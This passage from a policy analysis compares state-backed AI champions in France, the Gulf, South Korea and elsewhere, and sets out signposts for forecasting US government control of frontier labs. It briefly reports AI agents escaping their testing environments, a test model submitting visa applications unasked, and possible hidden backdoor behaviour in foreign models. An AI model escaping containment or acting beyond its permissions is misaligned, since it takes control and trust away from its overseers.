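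France's civilian government has given Mistral something closer to a protected market. On June 16, 2026, four days after Washington forced Fable 5 offline, France began extending French AI tools to all its civil servants and barred them from using ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). It had earlier tested an AI assistant with 10,000 licenses (DITP, *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique*, 2026). The assistant ran a Mistral model on a dedicated cloud with a French security certification.

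So far, the sums have been small. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) capped the ministry's contribution to the trial at €129,849. *AI and the public administration* (2026), by the government inspectorate IGAS, reports that the state's digital agency, government departments and the employment service together committed €53.6 million to AI between 2023 and 2025, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. In June the government announced another €655 million for AI through its France 2030 investment program, but Mistral would have to share that with the rest of the industry.

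Mistral also depends on American technology. It trains on Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft is helping it expand computing capacity in Europe. Even Asgard, the French military's classified AI supercomputer, came from a partnership between the French telecom company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to Valentin, three American providers control about 70 percent of the European cloud market. French public bodies can instead use Numspot, a French cloud company that a public bank helped found and that runs Mistral's models (LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026)).

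### Gulf states own their champions

In the United Arab Emirates, the government and its national champions share some leaders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs both G42, which builds data centers and AI models, and MGX, which invests in AI companies, so the government does not need a golden share to influence them. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns part of G42, and the two founded MGX in 2024.

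Owning an AI company doesn't give the UAE control over the chips the company uses. American officials worried that technology sold to G42, the UAE's national champion, could reach China, so G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, even though the US government owned no shares in it. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and got a seat on its board.

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data center complex in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved only the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42. In return for access to the chips, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers as well as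 its own.

A state can also buy shares in other countries' labs. The UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through MGX. These stakes could make the UAE a great deal of money if one of the labs builds AGI, and they probably help its officials get meetings. But they bring very few decision rights, especially at Anthropic, where the founders keep the deciding votes.

Saudi Arabia put its main AI business into one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 under the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain develops Arabic models and builds data centers. In January 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed on a framework to lend it up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data center capacity. A month later Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. The U.S. Commerce Department has approved the same number of advanced chips for Humain as for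 G42.

The kingdom is also working with Mistral AI, France's national champion. In Mistral's *Mistral x HUMAIN*, published in August 2026, the companies announced a collaboration worth "hundreds of millions of Euros," but not how much each would pay. They plan to develop models for cybersecurity and voice, and frontier models that work well in Arabic. Saudi Arabia would get models that it could keep on its own machines, and Mistral would get a rich customer and perhaps more computing power from Humain's data centers. Both would remain subject to the American licensing system, because Humain's chips come from American companies.

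A national champion may also rely on foreign models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model that started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from Qwen saved them most of the cost of training, but it left a showcase for Emirati AI partly dependent on a Chinese company's model.

### South Korea eliminates the weaker teams

South Korea has run its search for a national AI model as a knockout competition. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million), mainly on computing power, data and researchers. The teams aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry would review the teams about every six months and reduce their number to two by 2027.

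The first review, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then held another contest to fill the gap and chose Motif Technologies, a startup.

The ministry disqualified Naver even though its model could have been very useful to Korean businesses, because the government was paying for proof that a Korean team could train a model from scratch. The rule against borrowed weights did not extend to hardware, so all the teams could use Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, Nvidia promised more than 260,000 of them to the South Korean government and four large companies, including Naver.

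In exchange for its support, the South Korean government gets models that Korean companies and agencies can download and adapt, because the teams publish their weights. It doesn't get shares or board seats. Its main threat is to withdraw that support, which matters a lot to a startup like Upstage but much less to LG or SK, whose parent groups could pay for chips themselves. Naver lost the contest but kept its engineers, its customers and its own claim on 60,000 Nvidia chips.

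Competition helps officials avoid choosing the wrong company at the start and backing it for years, but it also divides scarce researchers and chips among teams that are all smaller than their American competitors. Even a team given the program's entire budget would have had less money than Humain put into xAI.

### Smaller programs in other countries

Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support domestic companies. The country's strongest lab, Google DeepMind, has belonged to an American company since 2014.

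Japan plans to give a new domestic venture about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion) over five years to build a large model. SoftBank is among the companies involved. Japan is also a partner in the American Genesis Mission.

Canada promised up to C$240 million toward computing power for Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The money came from a C$2 billion program announced in 2024.

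India's government has budgeted about $1.2 billion for its national AI program, which rents out chips at subsidized prices. In 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages and gave the company access to 4,096 Nvidia chips.

### How far behind are the champions?

The computing capacity planned outside the US and China is mostly much larger than the national champions are known to have used so far. Mistral, for example, trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia chips.

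| Project | Planned capacity | Main supplier of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's first large site, near Paris | 44 megawatts, about 13,800 chips | Nvidia |
| Campus near Paris backed by MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | 1,400 megawatts | Nvidia |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 megawatts, starting with 200 | Nvidia |
| Humain's data centers | 1,900 megawatts by 2030 | Nvidia, with some from AMD and others |
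| South Korean government and four companies | More than 260,000 chips | Nvidia |
| Each EU gigafactory | About 100,000 chips | Depends on the winning bids |

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). European companies and researchers could train their own models in these large computing centers. The Commission wants private investors to supply much of the money.

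An average gigafactory would cost about €4.3 billion and have roughly as many chips as the Solstice machine planned at Argonne. All seven together would cost about half what Anthropic was due to pay for computing and other commitments in the year after September 2026. They would serve many users, so no European lab could count on having all seven for one training run.

Differences in computing power give a rough idea of how long a smaller lab might take to catch up. Mistral's 44-megawatt site has about one twenty-third of the power of a 1,000-megawatt site like the one planned for Abu Dhabi. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a lab limited to the smaller site would need about three years before it could match what the larger site could train in the same time with today's algorithms.

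In practice, the gap between models can be much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Nolan describes Chinese open models as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier, even though export controls limit Chinese labs' access to chips. Trailing labs can copy published methods and train on the leading models' answers, so they don't have to repeat every expensive experiment.

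This is encouraging for Mistral, but the companies closest behind the frontier are Chinese. Mistral's downloadable models rank below Kimi, so on this measure they are more than three months behind. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, because they don't include the models that American labs keep for themselves.

### Could a champion give its country control of AGI?

A government can use its influence over a national champion to control AGI only if that company builds it. If OpenAI or Anthropic builds AGI first, France's contracts with Mistral, South Korea's competition and Saudi Arabia's ownership of Humain will give those governments no say over what either lab releases. An American company, the US government, or both would control the first AGI.

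A national champion might still build AGI soon after the leader. If an American lab builds the first AGI and Mistral matches it six months later, France could have its own system before AGI has changed much. This is plausible if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but less so if AGI speeds up AI research and so widens the leader's advantage. If American labs also stopped selling their best models, followers would have fewer of those models' answers to train on.

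For now, no national champion outside the United States and China looks close enough to the frontier for this to be its main purpose, and their governments' choices suggest the same. France has barred ChatGPT from its offices and put Mistral on military computers, but it hasn't tried to raise the money that frontier training would need. Mistral's record €3 billion funding round equaled less than three weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

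### What the insurance covers

The better reason to support a national champion is to have an alternative if the US government cuts off access to American models. The Fable 5 restriction was brief, but it applied even to close allies. A hospital system or tax office that relied on the model for its daily work would have had to replace it immediately.

A champion protects a country against some kinds of cutoff much better than others.

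| What Washington cuts off | How well a champion protects the country |
|---|---|
| American models | Well, if users have tested the local model and can switch |
| American cloud services | Only if the local model runs on a domestic cloud |
| New American chips | Poorly, though chips already in the country would keep working for years |

The last row is the weak point in every plan described here. A country that loses access to Nvidia can keep using its existing models and data centers, but it will gradually fall further behind. G42 and Humain are especially exposed because their plans depend on hundreds of thousands of chips that American officials have not yet approved. The Saudi state owns all of Humain, but American officials could still refuse to license the chips.

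A government may not need a national AI company to protect itself against losing access to foreign models. It can download a Chinese or American open-weight model, keep a copy, and run it on local computers for far less than the cost of training a new one. A copy of last year's model would be enough to keep most office work going during a dispute. The Cairo Review expects American restrictions to push more governments toward Chinese models.

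Downloading has drawbacks, however. Repairing and adapting a model takes people with experience training models. A national champion employs such people, but a government that only downloads a model still has to find them. It also can't rule out hidden behavior in a foreign model, of the kind *Sleeper Agents* demonstrated. And Chinese labs could stop publishing their best weights. The Cairo Review expects limits on foreign access to be among the first measures Beijing takes if it tightens its control.

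These are good reasons to pay for a local team, even one that trails the frontier by a year. But the team is a useful backup only if people use its product before an emergency. IGAS warned about "shadow AI," tools that French officials use without approval, and recommended giving every official a secure general-purpose alternative. If Mistral's assistant is noticeably worse than ChatGPT, a ban on unapproved tools may lead some officials to use them on private phones. The government would then be paying for a backup while its staff became more dependent on the supplier it was worried about.

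Governments could also protect themselves by making Washington reluctant to cut them off. Nvidia's best processors need memory chips that come largely from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the factories that make the processors need machines from the Dutch company ASML. American labs can't easily replace these suppliers, which probably gives South Korea and the Netherlands a stronger deterrent than a second-best language model would. ASML and Samsung are also Mistral's two biggest recent investors. Their shares give them an interest in Mistral's success, but France can't make either company withhold equipment on its behalf.

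## Which signs would tell these outcomes apart?

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office." President Trump had already told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so the office would probably have changed its name whether the government was about to take over the labs or leave them alone. The Pentagon said that the office's mission was the same and that its existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts thought the term was more aspirational than accurate.

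The labs' September safety accord doesn't help tell these outcomes apart, because a lab would have signed it whether it feared nationalization or expected to dominate the government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is one page long and has no penalties or timeline (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

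### How much should a sign change a forecast?

A signpost is an observable event that is much more likely under one end state than under the others. An event can be dramatic without being a signpost, if it would probably have happened anyway. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change that an event justifies:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) ÷ [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | H₅) × P(H₅)]

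Here H₁ to H₅ are the five end states and E is the event. P(Hᵢ) is the prior, the probability a forecaster gives an end state before the event. P(E | Hᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of the event if the world is heading for that end state. The result is the posterior, the probability the forecaster gives that end state after the event.

The table compares news of one more classified contract with a hypothetical law, passed by Congress, that puts government directors with vetoes on the boards of frontier labs. All its priors and likelihoods are illustrative, not estimates.

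| End state | Prior | Likelihood of the law | Posterior after the law | Likelihood of the contract | Posterior after the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 0.50 | 24% | 0.90 | 10% |
| Defense contractor | 30% | 0.15 | 22% | 0.95 | 33% |
| Public-private consortium | 15% | 0.60 | 43% | 0.90 | 15% |
| Arm's-length regulation | 35% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.80 | 32% |
| Company dominance | 10% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.85 | 10% |

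For the consortium, the calculation after the law is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. Dividing this by 0.2075, the sum of the same products for all five end states, gives a probability of about 43 percent. The law nearly triples the probability of a consortium and cuts that of arm's-length regulation by three-quarters. The contract changes no probability by more than about three percentage points, because labs would probably sign such contracts in any of the five end states.

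Even though the law is a strong sign, two forecasters who agree completely about what it means can disagree about what comes next if they began with different priors. One who began with 5 percent for a consortium and 45 percent for arm's-length regulation would end with about 20 percent and 15 percent, respectively, and would consider nationalization the most likely outcome, at 33 percent.

If a deadline passed without the law, that would also be evidence, and the likelihoods would be one minus those in the table. The probability of the consortium would fall from 15 to about 8 percent, and that of arm's-length regulation would rise from 35 to 42 percent. These changes are smaller than those passage would cause, because most of the end states don't need such a law.

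Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). With the likelihoods above, each contract favors the contractor forecast over arm's-length regulation by 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Eight independent contracts would favor it by almost 4 to 1. But the eight agreements largely came from one department's decision to buy from many suppliers, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single contract.

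### Twelve signposts

Choosing thresholds before the events helps, because otherwise people can read almost any news as confirming the forecast they favor. Fist and colleagues similarly recommend that officials specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous and what will happen if a lab passes the limit. The thresholds below are judgments, set high enough that an ordinary contract, speech or draft bill wouldn't meet them.

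| Signpost | Threshold | Outcome it favors | Where to look | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Officials take sole custody of a lab's newest model | Nationalization | Laws, emergency orders, company filings | Not met; labs keep their weights, though some copies run on government systems |
| Compulsory work | The president orders a lab to train a model or merge its team with another | Nationalization | Defense Production Act orders, lawsuits | Not met; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act but didn't use it |
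| Board seats | Government directors can veto releases at a frontier lab | Consortium | Company charters, laws | Not met |
| Pooled research | Two leading labs train a frontier model together under a board that includes officials | Consortium | Joint agreements, antitrust approvals | Not met; Genesis members share tools and data, but labs train separately |
| Revenue share | A lab gets over a third of its revenue from the government | Defense contractor | Annual reports | Not met; about 1% at Anthropic |
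| Clearances | Most of the people who train a lab's main model need security clearances | Defense contractor or nationalization | Job advertisements, contract rules | No public sign of it |
| Release authority | A law lets officials block any lab's model under published tests | Arm's-length regulation | Congress, published regulations | Not met; federal reviews are informal and mostly secret |
| Appeal rights | A lab overturns a release order through an independent body or court, and officials obey | Arm's-length regulation | Court records | Not met for releases; courts split over the Pentagon's blacklist |
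| Public disclosure | The law requires independent audits, and a regulator penalizes a lab that misleads the public | Arm's-length regulation | State regulators, lab websites | Partly in place; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Defiance | A lab releases a model despite a binding order and suffers no serious penalty | Company dominance | Product launches, court records | Not met; Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order |
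| Dependence | An agency accepts terms it had rejected because it can't replace a lab | Company dominance | Contract notices, audits of agencies | Unclear; the NSA reportedly used Mythos after Trump's ban |
| Secret lead | A lab uses a far better model than it sells for a year without outside tests | Company dominance | Chip purchases, power use, whistleblowers | Unknown |

Whether a government order starts or stops an activity matters as much as whether it is compulsory. The export controls on Fable 5 were compulsory, but they stopped a sale. An order to start a training run would give officials control over the researchers' work. Owners nearly always want that kind of control, while regulators rarely need it.

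Custody is also an ambiguous sign, because the government can hold a copy of a model for testing while the lab keeps its own copy and goes on selling it. Fist and colleagues want the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and try them out in a government facility. Labs could later use the same protections in their own buildings. But if officials required all labs to use the government site, the security program would become a step toward taking custody.

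The clearance signpost could also produce false alarms. The 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI contractors (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Labs could meet these standards by building a secure unit for military customers, which Google or Microsoft might do under any of the forecast outcomes. A better sign is whether secrecy rules apply to the team that trains the main commercial model.

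The table omits staff exchanges because almost every end state would involve many of them. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the government's Tech Force program lets nearly 30 AI companies place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each. This could help companies capture agencies, but it could also give agencies enough expertise to stop relying on the companies. It would be useful to check who writes the departments' technical rules after the two years, and where those people work next.

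### What the four triggers have produced

The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could push Washington toward deeper control of the labs, but they give little indication of which form that control would take. A frightening model could lead to a takeover, a consortium or a strict licensing law. If a trigger occurs, forecasters should therefore raise the probability of several outcomes, then use the signposts to distinguish between them.

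**A capability threshold.** A model might become dangerously good at hacking, biology, independent research or strategic planning. This is a stronger trigger for government involvement if the lab itself considers general release unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Dangerous capabilities have led to the most government involvement so far, including the June order and officials' influence over which customers get the strongest models first. All of it concerns access to models rather than ownership of labs. Barnett and Scher say it is an open research question which dangerous capabilities a government will insist on controlling alone. The June order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that is dangerously good at biology could provoke a different response.

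**Loss of visibility.** Officials might learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release. In 2026 several AI agents escaped their testing environments, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force due to recommend a policy, then warned companies that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification." Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael is supposed to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. So far, officials have responded to this loss of visibility mainly by demanding information.

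**Military dependence.** Once the military relies on a company's models, it may insist on overriding the company's limits. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic, then spread its business among more suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues report that the president told defense and intelligence agencies in a June memorandum to bring in advanced models quickly "from multiple vendors."

**A geopolitical shock** could be, for example, a Chinese breakthrough, a large gap in the controls on computing power, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its weapons in a way that threatens the United States. No event has clearly met this description. Participants at the May summit in Beijing considered talks on governing frontier models, but The Cairo Review attributes that mainly to the American model Mythos.

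The triggers can also interact. A Chinese breakthrough in hacking would be both a capability threshold and a geopolitical shock, and might increase the military's dependence on whichever American lab could match it. The Cairo Review expected the confusion over Fable 5 to strengthen arguments for clearer legal authority and mandatory reporting. The confusion did lead to more government control, as officials kept reviewing models, but Congress had passed no such law by the November midterms.

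### The bill that mentions nationalization

The phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures," which The Cairo Review quotes from Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, also appears in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that bill in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalization, but officials wouldn't have to choose any of them.

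The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include systems that can work independently for long periods, match human performance in most areas, and potentially change themselves in ways that escape human control. The second condition requires only human-level performance, so the clause might apply at about the time a lab built AGI.

The bill's less famous clauses would change more. Anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ training operations would have to join the program and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though the bill sets no maximum. These rules would apply to every company above the threshold, which fits arm's-length regulation, but they would also give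 the government copies of the weights and a written plan for going further.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the nationalization clause perhaps the bill's most controversial provision, and reports that the sponsors see the attention to extreme scenarios as a strength. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the clause for taking superintelligence seriously, though the institute would prefer a global halt.

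Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Two senators might propose such a study in any of the five end states, so the bill's introduction is weak evidence. A committee vote would be stronger evidence. If Congress passed the bill and the Energy Department then recommended nationalization over its other options, the probability of a takeover should rise sharply.

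### The Pentagon's AGI committee

In the 2026 defense law, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces, Congress told the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services. The committee must study how AGI might develop, what adversaries might do with it, and how commanders could override it.

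The members are senior enough to have influence, but Congress gave them no staff or budget of their own. The committee needs to meet only once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They warn that busy members could delegate the work to subordinates who write an acceptable report and put off difficult disagreements.

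In a March letter, Senator Jim Banks pressed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee, including what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed adding preparation for AGI to the permanent duties of the Pentagon's AI office.

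As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public record that the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that neither has happened. The first real evidence may be the report, due on January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part but may add a classified annex.

A chapter on AGI in a military plan would be weak evidence of a government project, because planners prepare for many things they never do. Budget requests would be more informative. A request for tens of billions of dollars to train models at government sites would point to nationalization or a consortium. Long-term purchase commitments to one or two labs would support the contractor forecast. A plan to keep switching among commercial models would suggest the Pentagon expected to remain one customer among many.

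### Dates to watch

Several tests will arrive in the first half of 2027.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Whether labs comply, and whether the Justice Department sues |
| Early January | A new Congress begins and all pending bills lapse | Committee votes on release authority, board seats or state ownership |
| January 31 | The Steering Committee's report is due | Budget requests, and whether they favor one lab or several |
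| About February 12 | The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end | Published rules, a new industry regulator, or more informal review |
| June 1 | The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models is due | Whether the same standards apply to every supplier |
| No fixed date | The D.C. Circuit answers Anthropic's rehearing request | Whether the court agrees to reconsider, and on what grounds |

The RAISE Act is already law, so we would expect it to take effect on January 1 under any end state. The first dispute under the act will be a better test. If New York penalized a large lab for hiding a safety incident and a court upheld the penalty, that would show that arm's-length regulation can be enforced against a large lab, which hasn't yet been tested.

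A law passed by the new Congress could be the strongest sign, because laws are public and hard to reverse. In January, sponsors will need to reintroduce the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which proposed federal oversight of developing and deploying frontier AI. They could do that in a day, so a committee vote is the earliest step worth much attention. The Democrats' gains in November may make a law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

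The task force's deadline is the end of January if the 120 days are counted from its launch around the beginning of October, but Stan reports that they began when members adopted a charter on October 15, which would move the deadline to mid-February. The task force has no legal authority or budget of its own, so other officials would have to carry out its recommendations. At its first meeting, it didn't discuss any new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models.

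Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may let companies establish an industry body that sets its own safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would favor arm's-length regulation if the standards were public, applied to every lab and came with independent appeals. If the largest labs wrote the standards and officials simply accepted them, it would be closer to company dominance. The announcement might look the same in both cases, so a forecaster would need to see the body's rules and voting system.

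Courts turn down most requests for a full-court rehearing, so a refusal in Anthropic's case would be fairly weak evidence about the labs' future. An agreement to rehear would be stronger evidence, and would normally set aside the September judgment in the meantime. The grounds of a final decision would matter too. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon didn't give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. If the company won only on that point, officials could follow the procedure next time and still blacklist a lab. A ruling that officials need evidence of bad intent would protect every supplier.

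### When secrecy hides the signs

Many of the most informative events could happen out of public view. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists each task in the June order with its lead agency and deadline. Outsiders can use the list to see when an agency should have acted, but not to learn the results of its classified tests.

Secrecy can make even a good sign much less informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials would move a lab's newest weights to a government site with probability 0.80 under nationalization and 0.10 under the contractor model. A confirmed move would favor nationalization by eight to one. But if the public learned of only a tenth of such moves under secret nationalization and half of them under the contractor model, the chances of hearing about one would be 0.08 and 0.05, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Hearing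 nothing would be almost useless as evidence, since its probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.95.

Unexpected silence can still be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. Similar signs at an AI lab might include well-known researchers who stop publishing, jobs that suddenly require citizenship, or a large data center with no announced customer. Company filings could also help, though American securities rules let companies leave out classified information.

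Labs also keep secrets. A lab that kept its best models for internal use might look ordinary from the outside, with unremarkable products.

Governments and labs can also manipulate these signs once they know others are watching. A government that wanted control without a political fight could rely on private phone calls instead of board seats and shareholdings. A lab that wanted to seem accountable could welcome an audit of only its older models. Signs that are hard to fake, such as a budget, a court order or the loss of a profitable product, therefore deserve more weight than statements.

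### When a crisis moves faster than the signs

A crisis could change who controls the labs before any sign reached its threshold. On December 26, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson announced that the federal government would take control of most American railroads, and it did so two days later. A federal official ran the trains until March 1920, but the companies' shareholders kept their property and received compensation, so someone watching only for government directors or share purchases would have missed the takeover.

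Congress had provided a strong clue in August 1916, 16 months before the takeover, when it gave the president the power to seize transport systems in wartime. Forecasters should keep track of the powers officials already have, as well as those they are using. For AI, the obvious ones are the Defense Production Act and the export-control laws. A proposal to extend either of them to model training might get less attention than a bill to nationalize OpenAI, but a frightened president could use the new power the same week it became law.

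A takeover could also happen without any earlier change in the signposts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis severe enough for officials to consider seizing a lab, and that they would do so in three out of ten such crises. The chance of a takeover would then be 3 percent a year, or about 9 percent over three years, even if every reading in the table stayed the same until the day of the crisis.

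Faster AI research would make signs that appear only every few months less useful. Fist and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the most worrying scenarios they consider, jumps as large as the one to Mythos come every week or even every day. Such jumps may not come soon, since they note that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If the jumps did come weekly, the Pentagon's committee could miss a dozen between its quarterly meetings.

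It may not be obvious when to raise the alarm. The Cairo Review says nobody has clearly defined when AI systems start to improve themselves without human help, and it expects no single event as unmistakable as the first nuclear test in 1945. Officials could disagree for months about whether AI had crossed a capability threshold. If a power cut or the theft of a model then ended the argument within hours, they would use whatever legal powers and secure buildings they already had.
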